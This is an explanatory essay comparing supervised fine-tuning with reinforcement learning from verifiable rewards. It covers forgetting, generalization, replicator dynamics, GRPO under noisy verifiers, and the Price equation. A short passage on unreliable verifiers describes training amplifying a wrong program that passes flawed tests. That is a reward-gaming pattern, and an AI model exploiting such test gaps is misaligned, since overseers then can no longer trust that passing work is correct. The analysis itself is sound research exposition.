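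Altering the model just before an update would change the training texts in RLVR, because the altered model would write different responses, but it would leave the target in supervised training unchanged. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes supervised training in the usual sense as the special case in which the source of the data is fixed and independent of the model. A textbook solution can therefore meet Jerne's criterion of prior existence only by coincidence.

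The two kinds of training also differ in whether they score a text by its effect or by its form. The verifier for the sum checks only the total, not the wording. The supervised objective compares the model's predictions with the target at every token. Suppose the textbook solution carries column by column and opens with "Add the ones". Training on it will make a model that tends to begin by rounding 487 up to 500 less likely to begin that way, although rounding up would also have reached 843.

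*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a possible effect of this in a very simple classifier. All the demonstrations are correct, but the ones for a given task share a style. As the classifier fits that style, its boundary between meanings can shift, so that it misclassifies some cases it had learned earlier. Reward-based training avoids this in the same setting, provided the classifier starts with no preference among the correct outputs and follows the exact gradient. The analysis covers only a linear model that outputs a single token, so it shows that this forgetting is possible but not how common it is in large models.

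During supervised training, the model doesn't produce anything for a consequence to follow. At each position, the software gives it the preceding tokens from the target text, reads off its probabilities for the next token, and moves on to the next position in the target. If the model gives the wrong word a high probability, that word never enters the text and nothing happens as a result of it. Someone might still call the supervised objective a strict environment and a mismatch with the target a consequence, but the model has produced no output for that consequence to follow.

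Finally, failures can change a model only if the training includes attempts that can fail, and supervised training on a textbook includes none. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not use failures directly, but it can still be selection, just as rewarded lever presses can come to predominate without unrewarded ones being punished. Leaving failures out does affect how much the model can improve and how quickly.

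### Sorting the methods

These differences don't always go together, and several common methods fall between a textbook and RLVR.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the feedback depends on | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of the documents | Match with each next token | No attempts, so no failures |
| Human demonstrations | People hired or chosen to write them | Match with each next token | No attempts, so no failures |
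| Another model's verified solutions | The other model | Verifier's verdict, then match with each next token | Discarded before training |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | A teacher's probabilities for each next token | No verdict, since the teacher corrects every response |
| The model's own filtered solutions | The model in training, or an earlier version | Verifier's verdict, then match with each next token | Discarded before training |
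| RLVR | The model in training | Verifier's verdict on the whole response | Usually become less probable |

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) describe on-policy distillation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. A small "student" model writes a response, and a stronger "teacher" model computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the responses and everything else is the same.

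A model can train entirely on its own responses without selection, as in on-policy distillation. The student generates a response, and the teacher corrects it token by token. If the student fails to carry a digit in a sum, the teacher's probabilities at that position favor the right digit. This is instruction by Jerne's criterion, because the correct form comes from outside the student.

When a model trains on another model's verified solutions, selection may well have occurred, because the verifier filtered whole responses by their effect. But that selection was among the other model's responses, and the model in training receives the ones that passed as finished texts.

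Of these methods, only RLVR and training on the model's own filtered solutions use the model's own attempts and judge them by their effects. How closely the filtered version resembles RLVR depends on how the developer runs it. If the developer samples from the current model, keeps the correct responses, updates once and samples again, the procedure is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. If the developer stores the correct responses and makes many passes over them, the model increasingly copies particular texts that an earlier version of it wrote, and the procedure becomes more like supervised training on a fixed set of texts.

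### Forgetting

If these differences are causes, changing one while holding the others fixed should change the result. The clearest attempt to test this concerns forgetting, a model's loss of old abilities when it trains on a new task.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) took a three-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions and trained it further on mathematics, science questions, and using software tools. Some runs used GRPO with no KL penalty, and others used supervised training. For mathematics and science, the supervised targets were solutions with correct final answers, generated by stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o). Six unrelated benchmarks measured how much of its earlier ability the model lost. Because the outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the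 best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new task and keeping the old scores. With GRPO, the old scores barely changed as the model improved on the new task. With supervised training, they fell substantially, and in mathematics they did so even when the gains were small.

This comparison changes everything at once: the source of the text, the kind of feedback, and the use of failures. So Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the science questions to separate the source from the use of failures:

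| | Ignores failures | Also trains on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own fresh responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Responses from other models | Supervised training | SimPO |

SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct response over an incorrect one, and in this experiment both responses came from outside the model. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised training. The source of the responses therefore affected forgetting, while training on failures had little effect. Lai and colleagues had proposed the opposite explanation at about the same time. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of failures, since SimPO's formula differs from the others in more than its use of them, but the two on-policy methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, are similar enough to make the comparison between them convincing.

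Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far each method moves the policy. Suppose the model solves 487 + 356 by carrying 20% of the time and by rounding up 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 75%. Keeping only the correct responses leaves 80% carrying and 20% rounding, the same four-to-one ratio as before. They prove that this policy is closer to the original in KL divergence than any other policy that is always correct. The distance is the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. A policy that always rounded up would be at a distance of 3.0, and one that always gave the 100-token textbook solution from earlier would be at a distance of about 69. On-policy training starts from what the model already does and tends to end nearby, while supervised training moves the policy toward its targets even when they are far away.

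*RL's Razor* tested this on a toy problem in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). One supervised version taught it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Across all methods and settings, the KL divergence from the starting policy accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. When the network was trained with supervision on the correct labels calculated to move it least, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. Supervised training on responses from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones.

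Training on the correct answers closest to what a model already tends to write protects its old abilities, whether or not selection is used to find those answers. A developer who already knew them could write them down and get the same protection through supervised training. For a language model, nobody knows these answers in advance, and sampling from the model is a practical way to find them.

Later experiments partly support this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on science questions with a model of the same family and size. Supervised training learned the new task faster but damaged more of the network's existing circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. The paper also found that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026)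 found something similar with a different measure of distance. A stress-test run of supervised training and a run of on-policy distillation moved the model almost equally far, but the model kept about 83% of its old performance after the supervised run and 95% after distillation. The experiment was small, and its reinforcement learning run produced an improvement of only 2.4 percentage points, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

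*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to models that learn one task after another. The developer has the latest version of the model answer some prompts from earlier tasks, keeps the answers that score well, and mixes them into the next round of supervised training, which reduces forgetting. The paper attributes this to the answers being the model's own, and cites a test in which replaying low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original training examples. But the low-scoring answers were presumably the model's own too, so the test seems to be at least as good evidence that filtering by score matters.

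Piskorz and colleagues pose the most direct challenge, because they varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. They distilled eight-billion-parameter teachers into one-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, running each setting three times. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the responses and 73% when the teacher did. Forgetting depended almost entirely on the learning rate. Whoever wrote the text, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower of two rates and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher rate.

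This contradicts *RL's Razor* as a claim about on-policy text in general. The learning rate alone can't explain the earlier result, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied it for both methods and compared the best outcomes. A more likely explanation is that in distillation the teacher's probabilities are the target in both versions, so training moves the student toward the same behavior regardless of who writes the text. In *RL's Razor*, changing the source of the text also changed the behavior that training produced. If so, using the model's own responses prevents forgetting mainly when the feedback leaves the form of the response open, as a verifier's verdict does but a teacher's token-by-token correction does not. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* fits this explanation less well, since its on-policy distillation did reduce forgetting.

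### The cost of discarding failures

Failures may affect how well the model learns the new task even if they matter little for forgetting. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) illustrates this with two levers. The left lever gives a reward half the time, and the right lever always does. Someone pulls them at random 100 times, 50 times each, and keeps only the rewarded pulls, about 25 on the left and 50 on the right. A model that learns to imitate these successes will pull the right lever two thirds of the time and receive a reward on five pulls out of six. That beats pulling at random, but the best policy is to pull the right lever every time. The model lacks the information that the roughly 25 discarded failures were all on the left.

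More generally, Qin and Springenberg prove that supervised training on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, a quantity that the objective can never fall below. Raising the bound helps at first, but as the model moves away from whatever produced the data, the bound becomes looser and a poorer guide to the true objective. They tighten it by giving more weight to examples to which the model in training now assigns a higher probability than the original source did. In the lever example, this recovers the best policy from the successes alone. Trained this way on 1,000 reasoning examples written by another model, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary supervised training. That is a difference of only three problems out of 30.

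The levers also show that the loss comes from filtering only once. Suppose the model samples again after reaching two to one in favor of the right lever. All its right pulls succeed and half its left pulls do, so the next set of successes favors the right lever four to one, and the one after that eight to one. After ten rounds the ratio is above a thousand to one, even though the training data never included a failure. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* likewise argues that a language model trained without negative examples can make only limited progress before it has to sample again. In this example, the repetition that Hull and colleagues' definition requires makes up for the discarded failures.

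*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a difference of this kind when training a model to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. Both versions of the training applied the supervised formula to the model's own responses. One kept sampling from the current model, and the model's responses quickly became shorter with no loss of accuracy. The other used fixed sets of stored responses for the equivalent of 350 steps, and the model's reasoning became only modestly shorter while its accuracy fell considerably.

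### Generalization to new tasks

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of training is about generalization, and it has held up less well than the work on forgetting. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model with 11 billion parameters on a card game in which it had to combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, and supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. In a second task, finding a route through a city, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of individual steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, and supervised training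 lowered it to 1.3%.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably doesn't reflect a loss of spatial understanding, since a model that kept answering "north" when the only allowed answers were "left" and "right" would score about as badly. Judgment by form could produce this result, because the supervised targets always contained the old words. But the prompts were also always the same during training, so the model could match the targets without using the instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) tested this second explanation by varying the instructions in the training prompts for the card game and for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and much of the failure disappeared. When the targets also included written reasoning, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on both changed instructions and harder problems.

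The two methods in Chu and colleagues' experiment also differed in other ways. Their verifier returned a written message as well as a score, and the model could read the message and try again. Reinforcement learning needed an initial round of supervised training, because without it the model's output format was too unstable to learn from. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier comparisons did not separate the effects of the training method from those of optimization, data quality and the starting model's ability. For models that handle images as well as text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the explanation in the data, and filters the supervised examples to narrow the gap.

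In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues reversed the result in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a base model with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, including science and planning. GRPO raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. For the supervised training, solutions from the model that had just been trained with GRPO worked better than solutions from a stronger model.

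Some of that gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO model 45.7%, and the model trained on the stronger model's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would give roughly 10%, so the 1.1% score suggests that the last model often gave its answer in a form the scoring program could not read.

Hou and colleagues then noticed that GRPO had used eight responses per problem and supervised training only one. When they gave supervised training as many correct responses as GRPO had seen, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. They next matched the total number of responses by adding about 98,000 incorrect ones, also as targets to imitate, and supervised training did as well as GRPO. When 90% of the responses came from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the stronger model, supervised training did better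 than GRPO.

For a selectionist, the most surprising result is the one for incorrect responses. GRPO makes failures less probable, but here the model learned to reproduce them and generalized better. Hou and colleagues suggest that a response with a wrong final answer can still contain good intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and that the model used those methods more often on the new tasks. Neither explanation depends on a verifier, so some of the benefit that people attribute to reinforcement learning may come from training on many varied solutions.

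However, nine tenths of the text in the winning mixture came from a model already trained with GRPO, so the verifier's feedback had shaped that model's outputs before it wrote any training examples. The experiment shows that supervised training can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, and even improve on it with some outside material, but not that supervised training would have found the same solutions without the earlier GRPO run.

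## How reward changes the frequency of responses

Biologists have an equation for how selection changes the frequency of each type in a population. If sample-and-reinforce training is a selection process, the frequencies of a model's responses might follow the same equation. They follow it exactly in one simple version of the training, but not in the versions most developers use.

### The replicator equation

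Suppose a model has three ways of solving arithmetic problems. In 10% of its responses it works out an answer and then checks it, and 80% of these pass the verifier. In 60% it solves the problem quickly without checking, and 30% of these pass. In the remaining 30% it guesses, and 10% of these pass.

A developer samples 1,000 responses and discards the incorrect ones. The 290 that remain are 80 of the 100 responses with checking, 180 of the 600 quick solutions, and 30 of the 300 guesses, so 28% of them include checking. If training makes the new model use each method exactly as often as it appears among these correct responses, checking rises from 10% to 28% in one round.

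Let p_i be the frequency of method i and f_i its pass rate. The fraction of all responses that use method i and pass is p_i f_i. The fraction that pass by any method is the mean pass rate, f̄ = Σ p_j f_j. The new frequency is therefore

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i f_i}{\bar f}$$

This is the replicator equation for separate generations, with the pass rate as fitness. Subtracting the old frequency from both sides gives a change of p_i(f_i − f̄)/f̄. For continuous time, biologists drop the division by f̄ and write the rate of change as

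$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Either way, a method grows if it passes more often than the average response and shrinks if it passes less often. Repeating the round gives these frequencies:

| | Pass rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 0.8 | 10% | 28% | 53% | 76% |
| Quick solving | 0.3 | 60% | 62% | 45% | 24% |
| Guessing | 0.1 | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
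| Mean pass rate | | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Quick solving becomes slightly more common in the first round because its pass rate of 0.30 is just above the mean of 0.29. The spread of checking then raises the mean to 0.42, and quick solving declines from there on, even though its pass rate is still 0.30.

The example assumes that the model learns which method to use without getting better at any of them. That is more plausible if each round uses new problems. On a fixed problem with a reliable verifier, each response either always passes or never does. One perfect refit would then remove every incorrect response, and further rounds would change nothing. Selection can continue over many rounds only if the types have pass rates between 0 and 1, as general methods do.

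### Where the plain policy gradient departs from it

REINFORCE and GRPO take a short step along a gradient instead of refitting the model to the successes. This has a different effect for the same three methods.

To see why, suppose the model has one adjustable score θ_i for each method and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j). Language models use a softmax to choose each token, though none has a separate score for each method. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out the average policy-gradient update for this case, with learning rate η:

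$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Apart from η, the right side is the replicator equation. But here it gives the change in a score, and the softmax multiplies by p_i once more when it turns scores into probabilities. For a small step, the change in frequency is p_i times the difference between the method's own score change and the average score change. Per unit of learning rate, the first step comes to:

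| | Change in score, policy gradient | Change in frequency, policy gradient | Change in frequency, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | +0.0510 | +0.0059 | +0.0510 |
| Quick solving | +0.0060 | +0.0086 | +0.0060 |
| Guessing | −0.0570 | −0.0146 | −0.0570 |

Quick solving gains more probability than checking, even though its pass rate is barely above average. Much of this gain comes from the decline of guessing, because the softmax redistributes the probability that guessing loses in proportion to how common the other methods already are. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't affect the comparison, because it scales every average change by the same factor.

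Checking still grows by a larger share of its own frequency, 5.9% against 1.4% for quick solving, so it would eventually become the most common method. But if checking starts at 1%, with quick solving at 69% and guessing at 30%, the same formula changes checking's frequency by −0.00008, so the best method becomes slightly rarer. It would recover once quick solving had displaced most of the guessing, provided the model still sampled it by then. Under the replicator equation, checking would have become more common from the first step.

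Taking the gradient of the log-probability corrects for how often the model samples each response, but with a softmax the remaining gradient is still small for rare types of response, so their expected updates are small too.

### Ways to restore the equation

Hennes and colleagues wanted learners that could adapt when an opponent changed its play. One of their examples is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, a policy-gradient learner has almost stopped choosing tails, and it is slow to return to tails because the probability of choosing it is so low. The learner does much worse when the game includes a third option that always loses.

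Their remedy changes one line of the algorithm. It skips the gradient through the softmax and instead changes each score by η(f_i − f̄), without the factor p_i. That factor then enters only once, when the softmax turns scores into frequencies, and the result is the replicator equation. In the arithmetic example, the score for checking rises by 0.51 per unit of learning rate and its frequency by 0.051.

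A language model in training gets only the result of the response it sampled. To get the right average, each result has to count in inverse proportion to the probability of its response, so a response with checking counts ten times. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this correction cancels in the plain policy gradient but not in Neural Replicator Dynamics. The updates in Neural Replicator Dynamics are therefore noisier.

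A natural gradient also leads to the replicator equation. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how far the model's weights move, and a natural gradient step by how much the distribution of responses changes. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, compare the choice of measure to route-finding. The shortest route from Rome to Chicago over the globe starts out north-west, although the route looks due west on a flat map because the cities have nearly the same latitude. They prove that, for any smoothly parametrized distribution, natural gradient descent is the best available approximation to the replicator equation, as measured by the average squared error in the types' relative growth rates. The match is exact when each type has its own score. A language model can't represent every distribution over responses, so its match would only be approximate.

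A penalty can have a similar effect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that if each update maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy, small steps follow the replicator equation. GRPO's usual KL penalty instead pulls the policy toward a fixed reference model. Mroueh solved the version with a fixed reference, assuming that the policy can take any form and that each round finds the best one. The solution multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by one factor and that of every incorrect response by another. The success rate rises above the reference model's and then settles. By Mroueh's formula, a model that starts with a 25% success rate would settle at about 81% under a strong penalty (a coefficient of 1).

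Cross learning, a simple learning rule, gives the replicator equation on average without correction. Each reward moves the probability of the chosen action toward 1 in proportion to the reward's size. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) add a term that pulls the probabilities back toward a fixed distribution, and they prove that the resulting rule approximates the replicator equation with mutation. So the departure from the replicator equation comes from following an ordinary gradient through a softmax, not from trial-and-error learning itself.

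This doesn't rule out calling the plain policy gradient a form of selection. Hull and colleagues' definition requires that success in the environment makes some variants leave more successors, but doesn't specify a number. In the policy gradient, success still determines which scores go up. But how common a response already is affects the outcome more than it does under the replicator equation, enough in the 1% case to reverse the outcome for a while.

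### GRPO with an unreliable verifier

Real verifiers make mistakes, unlike the one assumed so far. A set of tests may miss a bug in one program and reject another program that is correct. Rad and colleagues ask whether such errors only slow GRPO down or can make it learn the wrong thing.

In their model, the possible responses to a prompt fall into a few "reasoning modes", or recurring ways of answering, and each mode is either correct or incorrect. The verifier accepts correct responses at a true-positive rate, TPR, and incorrect ones at a false-positive rate, FPR. These are also the average rewards of the two kinds of response, so the advantage of being correct is

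$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

Let u be the total probability of an incorrect response. With one correct and one incorrect mode, the average change under GRPO is

$$\dot u = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[u(1-u)\big]^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The square comes from the extra pass through the softmax; under the replicator equation, u(1 − u) would appear only once. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, incorrect responses die out. If it is exactly zero, they have no average tendency either way, and if it is below zero they take over. A verifier that accepts 60% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.2, so by this model it would still teach the right thing, only slowly.

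Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They used GRPO with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and they flipped the verifier's verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 test problems on the first attempt. The results after 1,410 updates are averages over five runs:

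| J | Incorrect responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, hardly moved when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative, which is good evidence for the threshold. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that errors affect only the speed of learning and not the final result. The noisier runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final result.

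The formula also greatly underestimates the speed of the collapse. For a problem at the model's average success rate, it predicts that the verifier with J = −0.1 should at first change accuracy about fifteen times more slowly than the perfect verifier. In fact, that verifier lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, while the perfect verifier raised it by 8.0. One possible reason, which Rad and colleagues suggest, is that a failing model writes longer responses. The training software gives a reward of zero to any response it has to cut off, which adds further errors.

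The model assumes that each mode has its own score, whereas a real language model's responses share weights. It also assumes small steps on fresh samples, so clipping doesn't affect the leading term. The formula gives average frequencies, and with a finite group the actual frequencies fluctuate around them. The size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Rad and colleagues compare them to genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in small populations.

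The most restrictive assumption is that the verifier treats all incorrect responses alike. The random flips in the experiment guaranteed this, but a real verifier may consistently accept particular wrong answers. Suppose it rejects 5% of correct programs at random and nearly all incorrect ones, but always accepts one wrong program that happens to satisfy the tests. Although J would be well above 0.9, under the replicator equation the wrong program's frequency relative to the correct ones would grow by about 5% every round, because its pass rate is the highest.

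### Competition among correct responses

When a model has several correct ways to answer, Rad and colleagues' equations predict that GRPO will eventually leave only one. Let y_i be the share of mode i among the correct responses. Its rate of change is proportional to

$$y_i\,\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big)$$

In the earlier example, 80% of the model's correct responses to 487 + 356 use carrying and 20% use rounding up. The sum of the squares is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Carrying's share is above this threshold and grows, while rounding up's share is below it and shrinks. The incorrect modes instead become more evenly spread as they decline.

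Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The more common of two correct responses is sampled more often, so it receives more updates. The paper shows that the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct responses' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so any initial lead widens. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the one that began as the most probable ended up with nearly all the probability. When all three began equally probable, chance determined which one became dominant. The simulation gave every output its own score, so it confirms the algebra but does not show that language models behave this way.

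In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) conclude, unlike Rad and colleagues, that GRPO has no average tendency to change the ratio between two correct responses. In their analysis, the ratio drifts only at random, because each batch is finite. The two analyses differ because they use different gradients. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that training follows a natural gradient, which gives the replicator equation, under which two responses with equal pass rates keep their ratio. Rad and colleagues follow the ordinary gradient, which is closer to what GRPO's formula specifies.

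Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive a winner-take-all pattern for STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning. A perfect refit wouldn't produce this pattern, since it divides the probability of every correct response by the same number. Their result therefore depends on how they model the update.

Both accounts of GRPO predict that variety among correct responses will shrink, but they differ on which type of response will remain. If the ordinary gradient determines the outcome, carrying should take over in nearly every run. Under pure drift, a type's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so rounding should take over in about one run in five. Repeating the same training many times from the same starting model could distinguish the two accounts.

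There is some evidence of concentration in full-sized training runs. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) allows for responses that affect one another. It groups responses into a "strategy" if an update on one tends to raise the probability of the others and further updates affect them similarly. On a set of mathematics problems, pairs of responses that used the same recognizable method affected each other much more than pairs that used different methods. Huang, Xu and Li prove that, under conditions they consider typical of RLVR, one strategy will very likely end up with nearly all the probability, though the theorem doesn't predict which one.

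Huang and colleagues found that five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty, improved accuracy for a time in two families of models before it fell abruptly. They attribute the fall to the models losing alternative strategies. Training that prompted the model to use several methods and kept any one from getting too far ahead avoided the collapse. Lochab and colleagues also got better results by giving extra weight to underrepresented correct responses. On one mathematics competition, this raised the chance that at least one of 64 responses was correct by up to ten percentage points. These results suggest that the concentration is real and harmful, but they don't establish that the mechanism in Rad and colleagues' equations causes it.

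The winner-take-all result fits awkwardly with a selectionist account. Carrying and rounding pass the verifier equally often, and rounding declines because it was rarer to begin with. Reward drives the update, but the change in the ratio between the two doesn't meet Hull and colleagues' requirement that a difference in success cause the difference in replication. GRPO can therefore select correct responses over incorrect ones and also favor some correct responses over others for a different reason.

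### The Price equation and the law of effect

The replicator equation tracks the frequencies of types. A researcher may care more about an average, such as how long a model's responses are. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, covers this case. If z is any measurable property of a response and f is its pass rate, then

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f} + \text{everything else}$$

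The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive if responses with more of the property tend to pass more often. It measures the part of the change that counts as selection in the equation. The remainder is the change due to all other causes, such as copying errors or a change in the surroundings.

In the arithmetic example, suppose responses with checking take 400 tokens, quick solutions 150 and guesses 20. The average starts at 136 tokens. The covariance between length and pass rate is about 20.2, and dividing it by the average pass rate of 0.29 gives an increase of 69.5, so the average should reach 205.5 after one round. Length increases because the longer methods pass more often, even though the verifier doesn't measure it. If the refitted model's responses actually average 190 tokens, the selection term is still +69.5 and the remainder is −15.5.

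If the property is the pass rate itself, the covariance is the variance of the pass rate, which is 0.0369 here. Dividing this by the mean pass rate of 0.29 gives an increase of about 0.13, which raises the mean to 0.42. The mean pass rate rises only as long as methods differ in how often they pass.

Some behavior analysts have used the Price equation to make Skinner's thesis precise. Borgstede and Anselme (2024), in *Model-Based Estimates for Operant Selection*, apply a version called the covariance-based law of effect, which Borgstede had developed with Frank Eggert:

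$$\Delta\bar b = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(b, c) + \delta$$

Here b is a quantity of behavior, such as the number of pecks at a disk. The average is over repeated occasions in one animal's life instead of over the members of a population. The consequence c is an event that predicts evolutionary fitness, such as getting food, and β is the slope relating this event to fitness. The term δ covers all changes that don't come from selection. Pecking increases by selection if the animal tends to get more food on the occasions when it pecks more. In a close parallel for a language model, b would be the amount of checking in a response and c would be the verifier's score.

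Borgstede and Anselme used the equation to estimate selection in nine pigeons. The pigeons foraged on a board with 60 covered holes. The 30 holes on one side each held a grain or pea, the 30 on the other side were empty, and a colored panel marked each side. The researchers compared the first and fourth days of training on three measures: the share of time spent on the side with food, pecks per second there, and food items obtained per peck. The product of these measures is the rate at which the bird obtained food.

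Borgstede and Anselme estimated selection by comparing each pigeon with a hypothetical one whose behavior had not been selected. For time on the food side, they kept the bird's pecking speed and accuracy from day 4 and calculated how much time there would have produced food at only the day 1 rate. They counted the difference between that and the actual time as selection. The average estimates were 0.38 for time, 0.38 for speed and 0.06 for accuracy. All three estimates were positive for every pigeon and statistically significant.

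These estimates can't provide evidence that selection occurred, because the calculation assumes that it did. The average time on the food side fell from 80% to 76%, yet its selection estimate was strongly positive. Because the rate of food is the product of the three measures, each estimate equals the measure's day 4 value multiplied by the same fraction, which is the rise in the rate of food divided by the day 4 rate. Every pigeon obtained food faster on day 4, so all 27 estimates had to be positive, whatever caused the improvement. Borgstede and Anselme caution that the estimates aren't independent, and that each shows how much change selection would account for if it had acted on that measure alone.

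### Can an identity show that a process is selection?

The same difficulty affects the Price equation as a whole. It is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any change in any population once someone assigns fitness values. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to algorithmic learning in general as well as to natural selection. If every way of training a model satisfies the equation, satisfying it can't show that a particular method is selection.

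The replicator equation has the same weakness if fitness can be anything. For example, supervised training on a textbook might raise carrying from 20% of a model's responses to 60% and lower everything else from 80% to 40%. If carrying has a fitness of 3 and everything else has a fitness of 0.5, the mean fitness is 1 and the equation gives the new frequencies exactly, although the model never produced a response for anyone to score. In general, calculating each type's fitness from its growth rate guarantees a perfect fit. Rad and colleagues do something similar when they write GRPO in replicator form, since the "fitness" in their equation already includes how common each mode is. Their comparison of GRPO to natural selection therefore doesn't settle whether GRPO is selection by consequences.

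Borgstede and Anselme accept that the covariance-based law of effect makes no testable predictions by itself, but they reply that this is often true of fundamental principles. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, does not predict how any particular system will behave until a physicist adds a law for the force, such as gravity. In their view, the law of effect defines operant selection, and specific models built on it can be tested against data.

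The analogy is sound, but an account of selection also needs a measure of fitness that doesn't come from the change the account is supposed to explain. A physicist can calculate the gravitational force on a planet without first observing its acceleration. The pigeon estimates lack such an independent measure, because selection is inferred from the improvement itself.

In language model training, a researcher can measure how often a model checks its work, and how often the responses that include a check pass, before an update. The replicator equation then predicts how often the model will check its work after the update. This prediction is correct for rejection sampling with a perfect refit but wrong for the plain policy gradient.

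With fitness measured in advance, the equation is also wrong for supervised training on a textbook. If rounding passes 95% of the time and carrying passes 90%, a textbook that always carries will still make carrying more common, because the pass rates of the model's own responses play no part in this training. This version of the equation therefore distinguishes supervised training from sample-and-reinforce training, although the bare identity fits both.

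The experiment with unreliable verifiers also contains a better comparison than the hypothetical pigeon, because it measures what happens without selection for correctness instead of assuming it. With J at zero, the model still sampled responses and received rewards and updates, but the rewards did not depend on correctness. It improved by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 8.0 with the perfect verifier. The 7.4-point difference presumably arose because the perfect verifier's rewards depended on correctness. The comparison is imperfect because the random verifier also gave far more rewards.

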